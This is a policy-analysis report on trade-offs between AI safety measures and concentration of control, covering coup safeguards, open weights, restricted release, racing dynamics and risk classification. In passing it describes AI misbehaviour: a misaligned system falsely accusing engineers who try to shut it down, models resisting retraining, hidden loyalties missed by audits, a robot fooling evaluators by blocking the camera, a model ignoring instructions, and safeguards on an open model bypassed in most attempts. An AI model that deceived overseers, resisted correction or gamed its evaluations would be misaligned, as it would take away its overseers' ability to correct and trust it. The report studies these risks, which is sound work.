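AI whistleblowing creates the opposite problem. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent overseers when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would take the place of leaks from officials who might once have been ordered to help. But a misaligned system with a channel to the outside could falsely accuse the engineers trying to shut it down.

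Even a defence against tampering can backfire. A hidden loyalty has to survive later training, so someone who plants one may need to make the model resist correction. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers whether defenders could train a model to resist having loyalties inserted, but leaves the question open. Such a model would raise the same difficulty as a Claude that resisted any retraining it thought illegitimate.

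### Whether human rule would be less bad

How much coup risk is worth accepting to prevent an AI takeover depends on which outcome is worse. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson argues that a human takeover might be worse because people often fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He concedes that future models may be less kind, because more of their training will reward economic output. Many people would choose a human ruler, who at least has human needs and feelings.

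Comparing the average person with the average AI may be a poor guide to which takeover would be worse, since a typical person would not seize power. AI values are also much more uncertain than human ones, as the longer online discussion of *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* acknowledges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human decency follows a bell curve around 0, with about two-thirds of people between −1 and 1, and that AI decency follows a bell curve around 1 that is three times as wide. If only those below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. The AI systems that took over would be worse than the people who did, even though AI would be better on average.

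This objection is strong, but the result depends on how wide the spread is. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better than AI takeover. The commenter also notes that Davidson claims in the title only that human takeover might be worse.

Davidson argued that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A participant in the discussion of Forethought's report replied that the same comparison could justify welcoming a coup. If human takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value, AI takeover would lose all of it, and a coup would prevent an AI takeover, then a higher chance of a coup would be good in the eyes of anyone who puts the risk of AI takeover above 10%.

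Another participant rejected the assumption that a coup would replace good and bad futures in proportion to their likelihood. A successful coup leader must trust AI to seize power and then hand it over. Few people would be willing to supervise the AI, because most would oppose the plan. If the AI hands over power anyway, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was already unlikely. If the chance of takeover in that world was only 3%, the coup would give up a tenth of the future's value to remove a 3% risk of losing everything.

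That answers most of the argument for welcoming a coup. The first participant added that a misaligned AI might hand power to a human leader only because the leader was still useful to it, in which case the coup would just delay the AI takeover.

The second participant accepted a narrower conclusion, that people who think human rule would be much less bad than AI rule have to look closely at how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. The following table uses invented changes in risk, in percentage points. A negative total means the measure does more good than harm.

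| Measure | Coup risk | AI takeover risk | Total if both are equally bad | Total if a coup is a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1.2 |
| Several approvals for emergency responses | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| A president's ally as chief inspector | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Someone who thinks a coup and an AI takeover are equally bad would want the emergency approvals and reject the president's ally. Someone who thinks a coup is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover would reject the approvals and accept the ally, but both would want independent audits.

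Davidson replied that reducing the risk of human takeover does not usually increase the risk of AI takeover, and that it is better to judge specific measures than the general question. Audits support his view. Even if a government required them only because it feared a coup by a company's executives, more people would end up searching for misalignment.

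## Open model weights and stronger defences instead of restriction

Audits, treaties and rules requiring several approvals are meant to restrain the people who control a powerful AI system. A developer can instead give up control by publishing the model's weights. After that, nobody can refuse access to the model or switch off a user's copy, whether the user is a hospital or a criminal.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models and sells the chips they run on, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges caution and sells access to closed models.

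### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban an account, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently ends these controls, because people can copy the files and run them on private computers. The download page for Moonshot AI's July 2026 model, *Kimi K3*, lists 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. At one gigabit a second, anyone can download them all in under four hours and pass them on.

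A licence can limit what people may lawfully do with a model's weights, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3 came with a restrictive one. But licence terms will not deter someone who is already planning to break into a bank.

Safeguards also do little to prevent misuse of open models. Anyone who has the weights, whether downloaded or stolen, can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. The model keeps its dangerous skills, because refusal training mostly teaches it when not to use them. Many attackers don't need to go that far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues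 work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but UK AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models.

A developer cannot recall a misaligned open-weight model either. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Its developer, Z.ai, could fix this in a later version, but the old one would stay in circulation.

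Open weights give users a model that no supplier can change or withdraw, and that they can run without sending their data to anyone. The companies that lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June would have kept access to an open model. Open weights also let outside scientists study a model's internal workings, which helps some kinds of safety research.

### How long a restriction buys time

Restricting one model protects the public only until someone publishes a similarly capable one. Several groups have measured how long that takes. Epoch AI tracks general ability, UK AISI tests hacking, and the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), has assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, on both. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

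| Measure | How far open models trailed the best closed ones |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI's hacking tests of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI's general tests of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the shorter estimates understate how far open models lag behind. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. But the lag in hacking has been shrinking. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

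According to Newsroom America, the top eight models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, were all closed in October 2026, but open models trailed them by only a few months.

Mythos Preview shows how quickly a head start can run out. Anthropic announced it on April 7 and in June expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In July, Kimi K3 became the first open model to attract attention as a rival. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found that Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest models at hacking. It never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

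In August, GLM-5.3 came much closer to the leading closed models at hacking. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though it still trailed the leading closed ones.

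The head start therefore lasted less than five months, but the restriction lasted longer. Independent researchers could not apply for Anthropic's best hacking models until October 6, about five weeks after anyone, including criminals, could download GLM-5.3. By then Anthropic had a stronger model to protect, so the delay still had some purpose. But a restriction that continues after open models catch up gives the company power over law-abiding users and protects the public much less. A company could avoid this by promising in advance to widen access once a comparable open model appears.

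On October 6, the researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, despite fears of a wave of attacks. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators can take months to trace an attack, and many never learn which tools the attackers used.

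### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro without restricting who could use it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed hacking ability rising as training continued. It traced the rise to cybersecurity material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises in the model's reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before publishing the model and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

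It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
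| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but the cuts had a small effect. Without them, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor, and they reduced that gain by less than 10 points. An attacker might recover the difference by trying more often. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five tries with the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the uncut version solved in three attempts. The real gain from extra attempts would be smaller, because the unsolved tasks are probably the hardest.

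The result was modest partly because hacking is close to ordinary programming. A model that can understand a large program and find out why it crashes already has much of what it needs to exploit a flaw. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned.

A developer acting alone also achieves little. Someone who wanted a better hacking model than K3.1 Pro could download DeepSeek's. Making every developer remove such material would require a regulator, whose authority would make it a new gatekeeper.

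Removing training material avoids some of the problems of restricted release. Everyone gets the same model, so Moonshot doesn't have to approve some customers and reject others. But defenders lose the same skills as attackers, and the company presumably still has the stronger version.

Moonshot's stated aim was not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a better model. If Anthropic or OpenAI sold a model that could shut down a power grid, Moonshot could publish one almost as dangerous a few months later without breaking its rule. The rule also doesn't account for the safeguards on closed models, which make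 them less available to criminals than downloadable weights.

### Whether openness spreads power

Open weights protect users from being cut off, but they don't give everyone equal power. Kimi K3's files would fill the memory of about twelve Nvidia H200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy. A hospital could rent them by the hour and change cloud companies if one raised its prices. Suppose the hospital runs one copy on 16 chips, while a technology company with 160,000 chips runs 10,000 copies. Both have the same model, but the company can assign 10,000 times as much AI labour to designing products, writing software or lobbying politicians.

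Much misuse, by contrast, needs little computing. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes took this to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it a way in. Open weights may therefore give criminals most of what they need, but ordinary organisations only part of what they need to compete with the largest companies.

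Users also depend on continued releases of good open models. Most of the leading ones come from a few Chinese companies. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI tools that generate malicious software and restricting exports of those that look for flaws. If the final rules covered model weights, Beijing could stop these companies from releasing new models, but it could not withdraw weights already published. Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects that open models remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible.

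The most optimistic argument is that large budgets will eventually matter less. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training a model with a leader whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year. They compare the models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls more and more slowly as training computation C increases, following the formula 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

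Better chips and algorithms help both developers, so the computation that $1,000 buys grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader's computation grows 14-fold. If both start at $1,000, the gap in loss after t years is about 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)). With the growth rates in the paper, this gives:

| Years | Small developer's budget | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
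| 3 | $1,000 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $1,000 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader spends vastly more. With an older estimate of how fast loss falls, the gap peaks after about ten years. The same pattern should reach users faster than small developers, because the price of running a model has been falling at least ninefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think capable AI could become as common as computers.

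They acknowledge that this result assumes models learn from a fixed body of human text, whereas newer methods let models practise tasks and learn from data they generate. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Cheap models have quickly caught up with the best on a public leaderboard, but among models of a fixed size the gap seemed constant or even growing.

They also note that small differences can decide a contest, as they do in a race. Hacking, financial trading and war are all contests, so this exception covers much of what people fear from concentrated power. The calculation also doesn't account for the number of copies each side can run.

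Gundlach and colleagues call the period when leaders are far ahead a "governance window". Trusted organisations can use it to design safety procedures before everyone has similar models, but small groups can also use it to accumulate power. Their model suggests that the window will close even if governments keep limiting computing power, but it does not predict when.

### Repairing the targets

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that if dangerous models will spread anyway, governments could put more effort into making the models' targets harder to attack. The Washington think tank published the article on June 29, a day before the government withdrew its export controls on Anthropic. It calls for a "resilience-first" strategy of strengthening systems, supporting openness and distributing control, and argues that restrictions work only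 briefly and divert money and attention from repairs. While officials worked on access controls, the administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The Stimson Center expected an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year, and GLM-5.3 arrived in about two months. That supports its claim that restriction is a short-term measure. Its claim that restriction displaces repair is weaker, because keeping a model from most customers uses no government money that could have gone to CISA. Project Glasswing also used the restriction to give defenders time to make repairs. The Stimson article accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos.

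The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rather rely on email filters and other defences close to the victim. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, partly by concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

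Resilience reduces risk without giving anyone control over access to AI. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from attackers, whichever model they use. But the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also affects defence. Hospitals and water companies may take years to replace old equipment, while a criminal can adopt a new model the day it is released.

Even a prompt repair can help attackers, because open-source projects often publish corrected code before the updated program reaches users, and the correction shows where the flaw was. According to a report from October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned such corrections to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could shorten the gap between publishing a correction and shipping it, but a hospital can't do this for a scanner that its manufacturer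 no longer updates.

### When attack is easier than defence

Open model weights are easiest to justify when a model's abilities help defenders at least as much as attackers. This could become true in software security. Developers can use a model to find flaws in their own code before releasing it, and fixing a flaw removes it for everyone who installs the update. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai defended its release on similar grounds, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too.

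An engineered pandemic may be much harder to defend against than to start. A software company can send one fix to millions of machines within days, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and then injected into one person at a time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators first approved a fully tested vaccine that December. Defenders also have to prepare for many pathogens because they don't know which one an attacker will choose.

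If a new disease had infected 1,000 people and the number of infections doubled every week, it would reach about 20 million after 100 days, even if a vaccine were ready by then. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which is enough time to repair a browser but far too little to build vaccine factories and stockpiles around the world. Gundlach and colleagues, who welcome the spread of AI, also warn that giving individuals access to abilities such as designing biological weapons would be a safety risk.

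Defence can still help. If masks and cleaner indoor air lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, the same disease would have infected about 140,000 people after 100 days. Such measures work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, and they don't require anyone to control AI. But they have to be in place before the attack, and no country has prepared all its public buildings this way.

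The case for restriction is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. Restricting knowledge of biological weapons also gives the controller less power, because few honest customers need that knowledge. This holds only if the restriction is narrow, and Fable 5's early block was broad, covering most biology and chemistry.

Removing dangerous material from training may also work better in biology than in hacking, since a model can be good at programming or even general medicine without knowing much about weapons. Moonshot's result covers only hacking, so it can't settle this.

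Governments could also control access to dangerous materials instead of AI models. Someone trying to build a virus usually needs custom-made DNA, and many companies that sell it already screen orders for dangerous sequences. A law could require all of them to do so. Sellers could then refuse a researcher's order, but they would have no control over how anyone uses AI.

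## What the cases share, where they differ, and how the conflicts have been classified

Screening orders for custom DNA would make an engineered pandemic harder to start without giving anyone control over AI, but most of the other measures give someone that control. Here are the answers to five questions about each of the nine kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it controls | Who holds the control | What else the holder can do | Who can check the holder | How long it lasts |
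|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | The best models' hacking abilities | The developer | Favour some security firms over others | Nobody outside reviews most rejections | No end date |
| June 2026 export order | Two named models | The Commerce Department | Cut off allies, win concessions from the company | Courts and Congress, slowly | 18 days, but Commerce may reimpose it |
| Chip controls | Chip sales, and perhaps later use | The Commerce Department | Trade chips for revenue, map other countries' computing | Congress, with little court review | Until China makes enough good chips |
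| Licences and agreed slowdowns | Training or release of new models | An agency, or rival companies together | Punish a critic, make customers wait | Courts, if anyone learns of the decision | No time limit in the Senate bill |
| Secrecy | Knowledge of models and findings | Developers and intelligence agencies | Use a stronger model unseen, spy | Evaluators on the company's terms, whistleblowers | Until a leak, publication or a rival's discovery |
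| One shared project | All frontier development | Whoever hosts the computers | Ignore the other members' votes | Members with their own chips or keys | Perhaps permanently |
| Training models to obey or refuse | Which orders a model follows | The developer | Plant a hidden loyalty | Auditors, unreliably | Until the next version |
| Joint defences against coups and AI takeover | Sensitive uses of AI | Auditors and approvers | Overlook their own faction's plot | Legislators from several parties | As long as the rule stands |
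| Open weights and stronger defences | Nothing after release | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody needs to | Nobody can recall the weights |

Whoever controls a capability has power over people when they can withhold something those people need, can decide alone when to do so, and know those people have no ready substitute. All three conditions held for Mythos Preview in April 2026. GLM-5.3 weakened the third condition by giving security researchers a rough substitute.

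The Commerce Department made the June decision alone, but the harm was limited because older and rival models were still available. For chips, the lack of a substitute matters mainly in training large models.

The availability of a substitute also explains why Anthropic's limits on military use gave it so little power over the Pentagon, which could turn to OpenAI. An agreed slowdown could remove this protection against any one developer's power, and a single shared project removes it on purpose. How much power a shared project creates therefore depends almost entirely on whether the host can act alone.

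Secrecy fits the argument less well, because the people who need the information are mostly overseers, who may not know there is anything to ask for. Approval rules give every approver some power to withhold approval, but only for the uses the rules cover.

### Measures that give nobody a lever

The pattern does not hold for disclosure laws, which let a state fine a developer but not withhold a model. Audits are similar as long as the auditor only reports. If a company needs a favourable audit before it may release a model, the auditor has something close to a licensing power, and it matters much more who appoints the auditor.

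These measures can't stop a release. Shared defences such as repaired software and cleaner indoor air don't depend on the developer, so they are the best exceptions to the control dilemma, but they are slow to build.

Catalogues of AI safety measures don't separate the measures that give somebody a means of control from those that don't. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 measures from 13 frameworks into four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. Disclosure and incident reporting fall in the last category. Operational processes include both audits and rules on who may use a system, although only the access rules let somebody turn a customer away. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends the catalogue with measures that organisations took after AI incidents.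 Both are useful for finding a measure against a given danger, but neither classifies the conflicts between measures.

### Who bears the new risk

Graham and Wiener classified the conflicts in the health and environmental cases they collected in *Risk vs. Risk* by whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, sets out the four possible combinations.

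| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of risk | Offset | Transfer |
| Different kind of risk | Substitution | Transformation |

Fuel-economy rules for cars produce an offset when cheaper driving leads people to drive more, which cancels part of the fuel savings. Putting less chlorine in drinking water is a substitution, since it lowers the risk of cancer but raises the risk of waterborne disease. A transfer occurs when a well-organised town blocks an incinerator and a less influential town gets it. Cleaning up a polluted site is a transformation if it prevents illness among the neighbours but injures some of the workers.

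The nine AI measures spread across all four types:

| Type | AI measures with this side effect |
|---|---|
| Offset | Chip controls, if they push China to make its own chips and it catches up |
| Substitution | Secrecy (less theft, less outside checking); one shared project (less racing, more danger of tyranny); obedient models (less takeover risk, more misuse by their owners); approval rules (fewer coups, slower response to a rogue AI); open weights (less dependence, more crime) |
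| Transfer | The June export order, which kept hacking tools from foreign attackers but also from foreign defenders |
| Transformation | Restricted release, which protects software users but costs some security firms business; agreed slowdowns, which lower the danger for everyone but may raise prices for customers |

Some of these placements depend on how broadly one describes a risk. An engineered pandemic and a tyranny run with AI can be described as different risks, but someone who calls both "misuse of AI" would count a measure that swaps one for the other as an offset. Several measures in the table could also go in two places. For example, restricted release is also a transfer if attackers turn from the repaired software to the software of organisations left out of the release.

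The scheme is most useful for finding people whom a decision-maker has overlooked. One reason regulators neglect side effects, according to Graham and Wiener, is that the harm falls outside their mandate, on people with no voice in the decision. The Canadian programmers who lost access to Fable 5 when Commerce acted to protect American security were in this position.

Wiener argued in a 1998 article that only the difference in risk counts as a side effect of a cleanup, because the workers would have run some risk in any other job. Similarly, Anthropic could already refuse customers before it restricted Mythos Preview. The power that the restriction added is the difference between an ordinary seller's discretion and that of the only seller of something many firms suddenly needed.

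However, the four types leave out whether the people who bear the new risk can get the decision reversed. This difference can make one substitution last much longer than another of equal size.

The proposed remedies for such conflicts also raised a small control dilemma. Esty thought Graham and Wiener's advice to consider all the risks together was too abstract, and preferred a small group of experts in the White House with authority over several agencies. Graham and Wiener favoured only modest centralisation and rejected giving one body the power to settle every trade-off, which they compared to a "physician king". Esty's group would probably overlook fewer side effects, but it would be harder to correct when it was wrong.

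A more recent account, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), sorts conflicts by where the harm goes after governments regulate it. Harm may move from regulated fields to unregulated ones, from visible actors to hidden ones, from centralised systems to decentralised ones, or from technical failures to organisational ones. Smuggled chips and downloaded hacking models fit this list well, but it omits movement from many actors to a few, the direction that matters most in the control dilemma.

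### Accidents, misuse and structure

AI researchers more often classify the risks themselves. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the usual division into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. It adds a structural perspective for harm that comes from the situation people are in. Its historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. The network's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely, and some historians think this helped start a war that few governments wanted.

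What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, its sensors had detected her early enough for an emergency stop, so better sensors would not have saved her. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Less pressure to impress the company's new chief executive might have prevented her death.

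Restricted release, the June order and chip controls are mainly meant to prevent misuse. Training a model to follow its designers' intentions is meant to prevent accidents, a category that includes much of what this report calls misalignment. Licences and weight security address both. An agreed slowdown and a single project are attempts to change the structure, because they remove each developer's fear that a rival will get ahead.

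The side effects are hard to classify. An official who uses control of AI to crush an opponent is misusing it, just like a criminal who uses it for a cyberattack. A restriction that makes the first more likely and the second less likely therefore appears to leave the misuse category unchanged, although the danger has moved from many weak actors to one strong one. If the controller grows so rich or indispensable that nobody can challenge it, the risk is structural and there may be no culprit to punish. Using this scheme to study the control dilemma requires splitting misuse by who commits it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with "bottom-up" and "top-down" misuse.

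### Four ways alignment work can backfire

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe four problems that could cause alignment work to increase large-scale risks. They wrote for governments and foundations that fund this work, which they think is very valuable if funders manage the problems.

| Problem | How alignment work could raise risk | Where it appears among the nine measures |
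|---|---|---|
| Relative progress | It speeds up AI's abilities more than its safeguards | Models reliable enough to lead AI research, which agreed slowdowns try to pace |
| False sense of security | People trust a system that only looks safe | Audits that miss a hidden loyalty |
| Dangerous valley | It makes a system safe enough for its developer to release, but not safe enough for society | Possibly the public release of Fable 5 |
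| Bad principal | It makes a system obey someone with bad intentions | Training models to obey |

Only the bad principal problem is about control. It resembles Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's "AGI alignment dilemma". The relative progress problem arises because a better-behaved model sells better, which pays for a more capable successor. Safety research can also produce ideas that developers use to build stronger models. Guest and colleagues doubt that this second effect is large, since many people are already looking for such ideas.

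Their example of false security is a robot that researchers were training to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded. A method that works on today's models can also fail on later ones, and its early success may persuade legislators that they don't need to act.

The dangerous valley is the range of accident risk in which a model is worth releasing for its developer but not for society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring its developer $5 billion and everyone else $15 billion. An accident would cost society $1 trillion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, because that is all it is worth. With a 20% chance of an accident, the developer expects to lose $10 billion and keeps the model back. Alignment work then cuts the chance to 5%. The developer's expected loss drops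 to $2.5 billion, so it releases the model, while society expects to lose $50 billion for a gain of $20 billion. The valley in this example runs from 2% to 10%, because release benefits the developer below 10% but society only below 2%.

Anthropic may have released Fable 5 from inside the valley, if the flaw that Amazon's researchers found was as dangerous as the government feared.

A developer can enter the valley without anyone gaining control over anyone else. But Guest and colleagues' remedies include licences, limits on access to large computing clusters, and tight security for model weights. They note that limits on computing could raise concerns about concentrated power. So a conflict that began with a developer ignoring harm to others can become a control dilemma once a government steps in.

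### Conflicts over speed

Some conflicts don't involve a controller. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes two that arise in everyday use of AI. Detailed explanations of an AI system's advice can tire people until they accept whatever it recommends, and forcing them to think through each recommendation adds to their workload and frustration.

The larger conflict of this sort is over how fast to build AI. A developer who mainly fears accidents has reason to go slowly, while one who mainly fears that a less scrupulous rival will misuse advanced AI has reason to build it first. Both may want the same audits and protection for model weights, and disagree only about pace.

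Suppose two developers are competing, and each trusts itself completely but thinks there is a 50% chance that the other would misuse advanced AI. The chance of an accident is 10% if both go slowly, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. Two developers moving at the same speed are equally likely to finish first, while one that races alone has a 70% chance. Adding the chance of an accident to the chance that the rival finishes first and misuses its system gives the danger as each developer sees it:

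| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer goes slowly | 33% | 45% |
| This developer races | 28% | 40% |

Racing looks five percentage points safer to each developer, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race in good faith, and each faces a 40% danger when it could have faced 33%. With these numbers, racing stops looking safer only if each developer thinks the chance that the other would misuse AI is below about 26%.

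This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because persuading one developer to be more careful would barely help and might make that developer feel worse off. An agreement could help both developers, but it would raise the problems of an agreed slowdown, including who may join it and who can check it. Each side would also be tempted to train in secret, since it would gain by racing while the other went slowly.

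### The climber who asks for chalk

The philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues against safety work without appealing to control or rivalry. In its example, a rock climber four feet off the ground asks for chalk to improve her grip. You are certain she will fall eventually, and the chalk would only help her fall from higher up, so you shouldn't give it to her.

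For AI, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI system will sooner or later cause a disaster, which the philosophers define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work is likely to postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. You shouldn't do something that you expect to make things worse.

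If all four premises are true, safety work is harmful. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't grow more dangerous with time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle whose conclusion looks wrong, and ask readers to find the faulty premise.

Optimists think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and machines, that each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last while causing damage takes no precision, and that even if safety and danger are evenly matched, danger will sometimes get ahead. Others propose safety nets to reduce the harm from failures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that some harm, such as death, is irreversible, and that these measures may also delay the first failure.

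Holists object to looking only at the first failure. If a terrorist is going to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village, they argue that you should save it, even though the first disaster will then be much bigger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later disasters are certain, but say that later AI disasters are not.

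That answer is hard to reconcile with their first premise, because if it is uncertain whether a great disaster will come, good safety work might prevent one. An example with invented numbers shows how much this possibility matters. Suppose a failure this year would do one unit of damage, the damage a failure would do grows by 20% a year, and the danger ends after ten years because people have learned to build reliable systems.

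| Chance of failure each year | Chance of any failure in ten years | Expected damage from the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 89% | 1.7 |
| 2% | 18% | 0.5 |

Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 20% makes things worse, as the philosophers argue, but cutting it to 2% more than halves the expected damage. The philosophers could reply that the danger will never end, and that over a long enough period even a 2% yearly chance makes failure almost certain. Nobody knows whether the danger will end. Given that uncertainty, their argument is a reason to distrust mediocre safety work, but not work that might end the danger.

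People may also learn from incidents with far fewer than 10,000 deaths. The swarm of AI agents that attacked unintended targets in 2026 helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. If people learn enough from near misses, they don't need an early disaster as a lesson, and withholding the chalk is much less appealing.

### What 272 experts expected

A government can't learn from a classification how large each risk is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find out with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 experts they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

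The study covered 24 risks, and each expert estimated only those they knew about. For each risk, the expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm to society, such as a lasting authoritarian takeover of the world. Experts made each estimate once assuming that organisations took no new measures, and again assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

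| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

Power centralisation fell least of these five risks, both in points and in proportion. Pragmatic measures removed about two-fifths of it, compared with nearly three-fifths of the risk from competition. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Among all the experts, 23.5% included power centralisation in the three risks that worried them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

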